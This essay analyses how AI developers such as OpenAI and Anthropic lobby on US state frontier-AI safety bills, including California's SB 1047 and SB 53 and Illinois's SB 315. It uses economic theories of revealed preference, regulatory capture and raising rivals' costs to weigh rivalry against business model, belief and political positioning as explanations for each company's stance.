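# What AI companies' split lobbying on safety laws reveals about their rivalry

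## The companies, the bills and how lobbying positions are recorded

Since 2024 several American states have tried to write safety rules for the most capable AI models, and the companies that build those models have lobbied on the bills, often on different sides. In April 2026 OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for some catastrophes. Anthropic opposed it and backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, called this the latest round of an "ongoing feud". By mid-May both companies had endorsed a third bill, SB 315.

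OpenAI and Anthropic also sign joint statements about safety, and both belong to an industry safety body with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. A split like the one in Illinois might expose a rivalry that the joint statements hide. It might also arise because the companies sell different things and so face different costs, because their leaders disagree about how dangerous the models are, or because one company is guessing which bill will pass. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each company did, and the record of that is patchy.

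Six companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google builds the Gemini models, largely at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and has released many of its Llama models for anyone to download. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Meta counted 20 million downloads of Llama 3 in the first four months. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, owns a large stake in OpenAI and trains some models of its own.

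The laws call such companies frontier developers and mostly define them by computing power and money. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Later bills dropped the training-cost threshold and put their main duties on developers with more than about $500 million in yearly revenue.

### How a state bill becomes law

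A bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one chamber of the legislature, then the same in the other, and then goes to the governor. SB 1047 went through every stage. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. Three Senate committees examined it, then three Assembly committees, and on 28 August the Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, as Ghaffary (2024) reported. The Senate voted again the next day because the Assembly had changed the text.

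BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a log of the bill's progress, lists ten amended versions between March and August, five from each chamber. A company takes a position on a particular text, so "opposed SB 1047" can mean opposed to the April version or the August one. A bill can also change substantially days before its final vote. California's next attempt, SB 53, changed so much on the Assembly floor that it went back to committee on 11 September 2025, as the chair explains in CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The final Senate vote, 29 to 8, came two days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

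The governor can then sign or veto the bill. California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, but it almost never does, so the governor's decision is usually final and lobbying shifts to the governor's office. Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a coalition of trade and policy groups had written to request a veto, calling the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. Threatening a veto can also be enough to stop a bill. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont killed an AI bill that way in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

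### Preemption

Congress could undo all of this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Some preemption proposals would replace the state rules with a federal safety rule, while others would remove the state rules and put little in their place.

The Washington research institute CSIS compares frontier AI laws in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which traces federal attempts to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. An executive order cannot override state law on its own authority, so the one President Donald Trump signed in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light federal law that would preempt existing and future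 state laws.

Both companies in the Illinois dispute say they would rather have federal rules. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would prefer that the federal government handle frontier safety instead of leaving it to "a patchwork of state regulations". Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI warned Illinois legislators about "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", PPC Land reported. A stated preference for federal law therefore doesn't distinguish the companies' positions. It is more useful to ask what each company wants done with state laws until a federal law exists, or if the federal law turns out to be weak.

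### The bills

CSIS found that the state bills share a core set of requirements. A developer must write a safety framework (a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks), publish it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities and take measures against the risks it finds. The bills that became law were close to what the companies already did, while more demanding proposals failed. So most of the fighting since 2025 has been over fairly small differences, except mainly on outside audits and liability. The newest of these laws, Illinois's SB 315, requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

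| Bill | Year | Content | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | 2024 | Safety testing and a shutdown capability for models costing over $100 million to train | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, US Congress | 2025 | Ten-year bar on state AI legislation, as part of a large budget bill | Congress dropped it in mid-2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 2025 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Passed in June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
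| SB 53, California | 2025 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| HB 4668, Michigan | 2025–26 session | Safety framework with mandatory outside audits | Not close to passage in June 2026 |
| S. 2630, Massachusetts | 2025–26 session | Safety framework; developers disclose whether they used an outside evaluator | At an early stage in June 2026 |
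| SB 3444, Illinois | 2026 | Public safety plan; no liability for catastrophes that a developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly | SB 315 overtook it in May 2026 |
| SB 3261 and HB 4705, Illinois | 2026 | Safety plan, child protection plan and incident reports | The Senate sponsor switched to SB 315 in May 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | 2026 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | Passed in May 2026; Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 |

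### Registered positions

Registering a position with the legislature is the most formal step a company can take on a bill, other than suing over it later. In California, the company submits a letter through an online portal, and committee staff list the bill's supporters and opponents at the end of their analysis. One Assembly committee's instructions, the California State Assembly's *Position Letters*, require the signature of someone authorised to represent the organisation's official position. A registered position is better evidence than a remark to a reporter because someone senior had to agree to it.

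A company can also register a position between support and opposition, usually "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". Committees record these conditional positions differently. The Assembly's privacy committee, which handled both of the big California bills, lists them under their own headings. The California Senate Human Services Committee leaves them out of its analysis. A third committee's rules from 2019–20, in the California State Senate's *Position Letters*, counted "oppose unless amended" as opposition and "support if amended" as no position. One committee could therefore record a letter as opposition while another left it out, so a company's absence from a list is weak evidence that it had no view.

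Each list also shows positions only at the time it was compiled. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed SB 1047 in June 2024, it listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus two groups opposed unless amended. By the end of August, according to a Senate tally that Pluribus News cited, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. The two counts may follow different rules, but that is unlikely to explain such a large swing.

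Illinois records lobbying positions through witness slips. The Illinois General Assembly's *Executive Create Witness Slip* form asks whom the witness represents, what position they take, and whether they will speak, file a written statement or only record an appearance. Each slip is filed under a bill number, but Illinois legislators often move text from one bill into another. A proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2643* (2025), would transfer the slips along with the text, which implies that they do not transfer now. Slips that companies filed on SB 3261 would therefore presumably not appear under SB 315.

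Congress keeps no comparable register. The closest equivalent is a list of supporters that a bill's sponsor chooses to publish, which leaves out opponents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, for example, contains 25 names, including Meta and Microsoft.

### Letters, testimony and statements

Each registered position in California comes with a letter giving the company's reasons and often the changes it wants. The letters are legally public records, but the public cannot open the portal that holds them and has to request them from legislative staff one bill at a time, CalMatters (2026) reported in March. Two bills to put the letters online never got a hearing, although at least ten other state legislatures already post theirs. CalMatters (2026) reported that it requested the letters the Assembly had received between 1 January and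 10 February and got them in May, after many of the bills had advanced or died. Much of what outsiders know about the AI companies' letters comes from copies that the companies or the recipients released.

Companies address some letters to a single official. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic set out its conditions for supporting SB 1047 in a letter to Assembly member Buffy Wicks dated 23 July 2024. Anthropic later wrote to Governor Newsom about the amended text.

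Testimony is fully public but usually very short. At the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, each side had two witnesses with two minutes each, and everyone else could give a name, an affiliation and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Two minutes leave little room to go through a bill clause by clause. OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 but later said that it had never supported the bill's liability shield and had merely been "silent" on it, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Whether or not that is true, a company's support for a whole bill does not show which parts it wanted.

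Companies also publish endorsements and give statements to the press. These take little money or effort, and a company can release them when it suits. But they put the company's reputation behind a position that anyone can quote later.

### What happens in private

Closed-door negotiation is probably the most important lobbying channel, but it leaves the least public record. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that SB 315 came out of months of such talks, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both took part, and that both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said that she gave up her earlier, stricter bill because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks. She did not say whose red lines they were, which makes the companies' motives harder to judge.

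Companies can lobby privately and publicly at the same time, and they sometimes draft bills themselves. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Anthropic was privately working to change or kill SB 3444 while opposing it in the press. The software company Workday circulated a confidential model bill on automated decisions among state lawmakers, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*.

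Occasionally a bill's amendments reveal what a company asked for in private. In 2024 a California bill would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. The Senate Appropriations Committee, whose formal job is to consider what bills cost, lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger. Pluribus News found that the changes "hewed closely to Meta's recommendations". The bill's author shelved it. California's lobbying reports show which bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not the wording it asked for, so a match between a company's request and an amendment is often the best evidence available.

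### Trade associations

A trade association lets a company oppose a bill without signing a letter itself. Members pay dues, and the association's staff write the letter in the association's name. When five companies joined the lobbying group TechNet in 2024, Axios (2024) explained that growing firms want such groups for support and "to fight off any bills they don't want".

The June 2024 list on SB 1047 named TechNet as an opponent, along with the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. None of the six developers appeared on it. In September 2025 the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53 and no other frontier developer on either side. The same two groups and the California Chamber of Commerce had jointly filed "oppose unless amended", objecting to the penalties, the reporting deadlines and the focus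 on large developers, so the company names alone would give the impression that no developer had a problem with the bill.

An association's opposition to a bill does not prove that any particular member agrees with it. TechNet's *Member Announcements* show that both OpenAI and Anthropic had joined before the October 2024 intake. If Anthropic was still a member in September 2025, it was helping to pay for a campaign to change the bill that it had just endorsed under its own name. Associations rarely publish how they reach a position or which members pushed for it. Outsiders can infer little more than that no member with enough influence to stop the letter cared enough to do so.

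### Money

Companies must report much of what they spend on lobbyists. They, or their executives and investors, can also give to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but some nonprofits that run political ads don't have to, so when one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the original source stays hidden. When the sums are public, they are the most reliable numbers in the record. They show how much a company or its backers will pay to influence who holds office, but give little indication of which bills, or which clauses in them, the donor opposes.

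## What a lobbying position can and cannot reveal

A lobbying record shows what a company did. To infer what the company wants, analysts borrow the idea of revealed preference from economics, which holds that when people have to give something up to make a choice, the choice is better evidence of what they want than what they say.

The American economist Paul Samuelson put the idea forward in 1938. Economists had been explaining purchases by the satisfaction, or utility, that buyers got from them, but nobody knew how to measure it. Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preferences by choices alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A shopper who takes tea when she could have had coffee at the same price likes tea at least as much. This works only if her choices are consistent. She fails the usual test, the weak axiom of revealed preference,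 if both drinks are on offer at the same prices on both days and she chooses tea over coffee on Monday but coffee over tea on Tuesday. Later economists worked out how to rank options from a limited set of choices and predict new choices from the ranking, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*.

The method suits shopping because a shopper has a real choice between things she recognises, pays for what she takes, and is one person with one set of tastes. A company lobbying on a bill may meet none of these conditions.

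### Where lobbying differs from shopping

A company compares a bill with what it expects to happen if the bill fails, and outsiders rarely know what that is. Suppose a company prefers no law to a weak law, and a weak law to a strict one. If it expects the strict law to pass otherwise, it will support the weak one as a replacement. Its support shows that it prefers the weak law to the strict one, but not whether it would rather have no law, which is usually what people want to know.

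A new option can also change how someone ranks the old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the friend. Similarly, a company might back a modest bill until the sponsor suggests a much tougher one, then oppose both because the modest bill now looks like a first step toward the tougher one.

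Beliefs make it even harder to infer what a company wants from its lobbying position. Beck uses the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who saw only the choice would conclude that Sam likes wasabi. Beck argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who also knows the chooser's beliefs, and notes that consumer theory usually assumes buyers know what they are buying. Lobbyists often don't know what they will get, because they have to guess how a regulator will read a clause and whether the governor will sign. With AI safety laws, people also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Two companies that want exactly the same things could end up on opposite sides of a bill because one of them thinks the danger is ten times larger.

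Taking a position also costs a company much less than it seems to. If a law would cost a company $10 million a year, and the company's endorsement raises the chance of passage by one percentage point, the endorsement has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. A few days of good press might be worth more than that. Endorsing a bill that everyone already expects to pass, or to fail, costs almost nothing. A position is therefore the strongest evidence when the company could plausibly have changed the result.

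Large spending is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether the spender supported or opposed a law. American firms spent over a billion dollars lobbying on climate between 2006 and 2009. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, proposed that the heaviest and lightest emitters of greenhouse gases spend more on this lobbying than the firms in between. These two groups presumably wanted different laws.

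Finally, a company's founders, lawyers, researchers and investors may want different things from a bill. Even if each of them ranks the options consistently, majority voting can produce a circular ranking, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Some philosophers deny that institutions have preferences, since they have no minds, although their behaviour can still follow a pattern that looks like choice. Outside pressure can also affect a company's position. *Breaking Ranks*, on business and climate policy, describes "strategic opposition", in which the dynamics of a business coalition lead a firm to oppose environmental rules. A company that stays quiet while its trade association fights a bill might be responding to similar pressure.

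Lobbying still has some value as evidence, but interpreting a company's position requires a theory of what the company stood to gain, and economists have several.

### Why a firm would want regulation

The economist George Stigler challenged the expectation that firms oppose rules that cost them money in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he wrote that an industry may have regulation "thrust upon it", but as a rule the industry acquires the regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later writers call this regulatory capture, a phrase Stigler never used.

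The argument treats regulation as a product. Businesses want to direct the government's power to compel people, so they offer politicians donations, jobs and help with turnout. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list what a business can get in return: subsidies, control over who enters the market, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers to entry are more attractive than subsidies because new entrants will want a share of any subsidy. A barrier can be as simple as a clause that exempts existing firms from a new requirement. Industries tend to win these contests because a few firms each have enough at stake to organise and millions of voters don't.

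Stigler's evidence was thin, and one weakness in it matters for AI. Among the states that limited truck weights in the 1930s, he found stricter limits where railroad hauls were short and trucks competed most with trains. He took this as a sign of railroad influence. Drawing on work by Daniel Carpenter, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks are less dangerous on empty roads. A legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern. They also think Stigler's "as a rule" goes too far. Businesses often fight costly rules and lose, and in the late 1970s the United States began to remove regulations that had kept competitors out of the airline and trucking industries.

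Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's theory into a formal model, makes the milder claim that a rule can improve safety on balance and still hurt small competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, where large established firms can afford to prove that a drug works far more easily than small innovators can.

Legal scholars have applied Stigler to AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them. The evidence so far doesn't establish that they do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. If companies were capturing regulators by flooding them with technical material, business comments should contain the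 most evidence, but for their length they contained less than other groups' comments. They also repeat Carpenter's warning that a rule matching what one group wanted does not by itself establish capture. Public comments are only one channel, though, and companies can also give officials information in private.

The theory that incumbents use regulation to keep out new competitors fits the state AI bills rather badly, because most of the bills since 2025 have a revenue threshold that exempts small newcomers. If these bills help anyone commercially, they probably help one large developer against another.

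Bruce Yandle's theory explains how private gain and public purpose can combine in support of regulation. When he went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to want relief, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) compares them to bootleggers who supported laws closing bars on Sundays because the laws brought them customers. Baptists lobbied for the same laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a public-spirited reason to vote for them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". Its assumption of two separate groups is too crude for AI, where the same company can believe that a rule will prevent disasters and also expect to make money from it.

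### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed when a firm profits from making its competitors' business more expensive. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, this strategy doesn't require large reserves or a period of losses. It can pay even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less, which lets the firm charge more. One example is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it. They also noted that firms may seek costly regulations that bind themselves as well.

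If a rule costs firm A 10 and firm B 25, B's larger loss helps A only if A picks up some of B's business. A gains overall only if more than 10 in profit moves from B to A. If 6 moves, A still loses 4, even though the rule has hurt B badly.

How much moves depends on the market, and a model in Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) lets us calculate it. Two firms sell an identical product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus their combined output, and the firms' only cost is what the rule adds to each unit sold.

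| Cost the rule adds per unit | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 10 for A, 15 for B | 41.7 | 1,003 | 711 |
| 10 for A, 25 for B | 45.0 | 1,225 | 400 |

In the middle row, the rule adds less to A's costs than to its competitor's, but A still ends up worse off than with no rule. In the last row, the price rises by 11.7, which more than covers A's extra cost of 10, and A also sells more. In Kennard's model, a firm gains from regulation only if the rule raises its competitor's cost per unit by more than twice as much as its own, so a small advantage in compliance is no reason to support a rule.

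Salop and Scheffman modelled a different market, with one dominant firm and many small rivals. There the dominant firm is sure to profit if

rise in its own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost × 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ))

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. The right-hand side is the amount by which the price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output the same. Give the dominant firm half the market and keep the costs of 10 and 25. If buyers and rivals respond equally strongly, the fraction is one third and the price rises by only 8.3, too little to cover the 10. If buyers respond half as strongly as rivals, the fraction is one half and the price rises by 12.5, which is enough. So the same rule could be good or bad for the same firm depending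 on how easily customers walk away.

Both calculations assume that the rule makes each extra sale more expensive, as does much of the theory. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on costs that vary with output. But a written safety framework costs about the same whether a developer has a million users or a billion. If a rule adds only fixed costs, 10 for A and 25 for B, neither firm has a reason to change its price or output, so A loses 10. A could still gain if the cost drove B out of the market or kept a newcomer from entering, but the cost of writing a report won't drive out a company with billions in revenue. Anyone who explains support for a frontier AI law by rivalry should therefore be able to point to a clause that slows a competitor's releases, exposes it to large lawsuits or rules out part of its business.

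### Evidence from other industries

Kennard tested the argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions that the House of Representatives passed in 2009. Businesses split over the bill. The aluminium producer Alcoa vocally supported it, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico.

The data covered 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it had disclosed lobbying on the bill and also publicly endorsed it. Nobody could observe directly what the bill would have cost each firm's competitors, so Kennard used two geographic measures: the share of competitors in areas where power plants burned a lot of coal, and the share in areas with coal reserves. If a typical firm's competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average on either measure, the probability that it lobbied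 for the bill was about 70 per cent higher than the base rate. The analysis controlled for whether the firm itself was in a high-cost area, to separate the effect of its competitors' costs from the effect of its own. Kennard describes the result as purely correlational. It also does not distinguish firms that set out to hurt their competitors from firms that noticed they would come out ahead.

The Colorado utility Xcel Energy is a more direct example of a company supporting a rule that hurts its competitors more. Xcel and other local utilities opposed a state renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. Xcel then discovered that the standard was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, and it gained market share. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard. Xcel changed its position after learning about its competitors' costs, not about the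 climate, so the change is hard to explain by a belief in the policy's merits.

Kennard's model also predicts that when the policymaker has no interest in regulating, the firm that would gain from regulation stops spending on lobbying because it has little hope of success. The firm that would lose keeps spending to make sure no regulation passes. Under an unsympathetic government, then, almost all the visible lobbying can be opposition, even if some firms would welcome the rule.

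The limits on CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are an older precedent. DuPont was the world's dominant CFC producer, yet it played a key role in developing the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted them. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that international limits gave DuPont and a few other producers a chance at new and better markets. DuPont had made a similar point in its 1986 position statement, complaining that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives needed to commercialise other chemicals.

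DuPont helped with a treaty but opposed regulation by the United States alone. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". This position makes commercial sense, because limits in the United States alone would have bound DuPont and left foreign producers free. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the company's behavior partly to profit, but also to the political impact of the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. These commercial, scientific and political reasons to act all arose within a few years, and even with the documents and a decade of hindsight, it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

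### How much support tells an observer

The precedents show that firms sometimes support rules to gain on competitors, but not that a particular firm is doing so. A single act of support is weaker evidence of this motive than people tend to assume.

As an illustration, suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be driven by rivalry or by something else. Suppose the company would support the bill 80 per cent of the time if rivalry drives it, and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. Out of 100 such companies, 50 act from rivalry and 40 of those support the bill. The other 50 act from something else and 30 of those support it. Rivalry therefore drives 40 of the 70 supporters, or about 57 per cent, so learning that a company supports the bill raises the observer's estimate only slightly from 50 per cent.

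Even odds are a generous starting point for the rivalry explanation. If the observer gives rivalry, business model, belief and positioning a quarter each and keeps the same 80 and 60 per cent, seeing support raises the probability of rivalry only from 25 to about 31 per cent. Opposition would be somewhat more informative, lowering the probability of rivalry from 50 to 33 per cent if the observer starts at even odds.

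More evidence of the same kind raises confidence slowly. Moving from even odds to above 90 per cent would take eight independent acts of support, and a company's positions on similar bills in several states aren't independent, since the same staff probably decided them for the same reasons. One observation that is five times likelier under rivalry than otherwise would shift an observer's estimate more than five ordinary endorsements would, raising it from 50 to 83 per cent. It therefore makes sense to look for behaviour that is much likelier under one explanation than under the others. In practice a company can have several motives at once, so the realistic aim is to find out which mattered most.

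### What each explanation predicts

If rivalry drives a company's lobbying, its position on a bill should depend on what the bill would cost its competitors. It should push hardest for clauses that affect a particular feature of a competitor's business, and lose interest if an amendment exempts that competitor. It should also care at least as much about who the bill covers as about what it requires.

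If the business-model explanation is right, a company's position depends on its own costs and would be the same if it had no competitors. Companies that make money in similar ways should take the same side, even if they are bitter competitors. A developer that lets anyone download its models, as Meta has done, should resist duties to control a model after release, whether or not its competitors have the same duties. Ownership may also matter. Finnegan and Meckling, writing about climate policy, argue that short-term owners press companies to maximise short-term profits, which makes it harder for those companies to accept costs today for gains later.

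If a company's lobbying reflects its leaders' belief that the risk is serious, they should have said so before there was any bill to lobby on, spent money on addressing it when no law required them to, and taken much the same position in every state. Leaders who believe this may still oppose safety bills. Two executives who agree about the danger can disagree about whether outside auditors would reduce it, and either might oppose a rule they think is useless, even if it would hurt a competitor.

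If positioning is the main motive, a company's stance should depend more on timing than on a bill's text. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge*, argues that a firm's strategy depends on whether a rule would help or hurt it and on how much regulatory pressure it perceives. A firm that expects to lose from a rule may fight it while it looks stoppable and start bargaining once it looks likely to pass. Such a firm would endorse bills late and might take different positions in Sacramento and Washington in the same month.

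### Observations that separate the explanations

A company's support for a rule that would hurt it more than anyone else is the best evidence that it believes in the rule, because its rivalries and its business model both give it reason to oppose it. Positioning could still explain the support if the bill had no chance of passing or the company badly needed goodwill. The support is therefore strongest as evidence when the bill's outcome was uncertain and the company committed resources to backing it.

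It is hard to know which companies a rule hurts most, because they don't publish their compliance costs. Low costs can also be a result of belief. Suppose a developer starts testing its models carefully because its founders are worried, and years later a bill requires careful testing. The developer can now comply cheaply while its competitors can't, so its support for the bill is equally consistent with belief and rivalry. An observer would have to look at clauses that go beyond what the company already does. Support for those clauses would suggest belief, while support only for clauses that match its existing practice would look more like commercial interest.

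When a company's private position on a bill differs from its public one, this suggests that the company is positioning itself rather than stating its real view. The clearest case is a company that endorses a bill in the press and asks legislators to remove its main requirements. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, because negotiators routinely ask for more than they expect to get, and a company can sincerely support a bill while trying to fix a clause it thinks is badly written. The wording of a private request is often more useful than the fact that the company made one, because it shows which duty the company was trying to escape or whom it wanted the law to cover.

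When a split between two companies ends because legislators remove one clause, the disagreement was probably about that clause. This is evidence against a general wish to hurt a competitor, since a company with that wish would find something else to object to. Rivalry could still be the motive if the clause burdened only one of the companies. If the clause would have cost the objecting company a lot, its business model is enough to explain the objection. If it would have cost both about the same, they more likely disagreed about whether it would work. This test is most useful for Illinois's liability shield and audit requirement.

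A company's change of position after an incident could reflect either belief or positioning, because an accident provides new evidence about risk and also makes opposition embarrassing. If the company has changed its mind, it should keep its new position after attention fades and also change what it does inside its own laboratories. If it was only responding to the public mood, it would be expected to drift back. If rivalry drives its lobbying, its position should stay the same unless the incident happened at a competitor, in which case it should become more enthusiastic about a rule against what the competitor did.

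## California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 would have required more of developers than most of the bills that followed it. The fight over it is also the best documented of these fights, because OpenAI's letter and both of Anthropic's are public in full.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so the companies were lobbying over costs they expected to face later.

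Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to run its tests before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

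An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees could take concerns to the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, and developers could not stop or punish them. The bill would also require companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

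The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap.

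The committee called these requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. That is true of the testing and the protocol. But a company can change a voluntary protocol whenever it likes, and it faces no fine if the protocol is bad.

### The August amendments

On 15 August 2024 Senator Wiener amended the bill heavily. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state could no longer fine a developer unless a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, whose main powers went to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning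 someone else's model would have no duties under the bill.

The legal standard also changed, from requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk to requiring them to take "reasonable care". Brookings, a Washington research institute, judged that the new standard was probably less rigorous but more legally certain, since courts have applied it for centuries. A court assessing whether a developer had met it would consider the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

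Some changes made the bill stricter. The final version required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to a regulator. It also required the first audits in 2026, two years earlier than the June version.

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI still opposed the bill and thought the changes did more to "appease a couple of leading AI companies" than to help academics and open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). But one of the leading companies came out against the bill soon afterward.

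### OpenAI

On 21 August Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the amended bill. He argued that regulating frontier models should be a federal matter because threats such as biological weapons concern national security (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise and that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. States could still legislate on subjects like deepfakes and bias in hiring, he added. He also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

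Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies overseeing the safety protocols. He did not object to what the protocols had to contain or claim that OpenAI would struggle to comply. OpenAI already had a similar document, its Preparedness Framework. If compliance costs were the main problem, Kwon could have named the expensive clauses. Still, companies have good reason to present a commercial objection as a matter of principle, and he did not discuss the liability clauses.

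Rivalry explains OpenAI's opposition even less well. Meta was giving away models that competed with OpenAI's paid ones, and the bill would probably have burdened Meta more than OpenAI. If OpenAI had wanted to hurt Meta, it would have supported the bill or at least kept quiet.

Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and strengthen AI education. None of that would have put a binding safety duty on OpenAI. In August 2024, the practical alternative to SB 1047 was the voluntary commitments that companies had already made. OpenAI may still have sincerely believed that federal rules were the better remedy.

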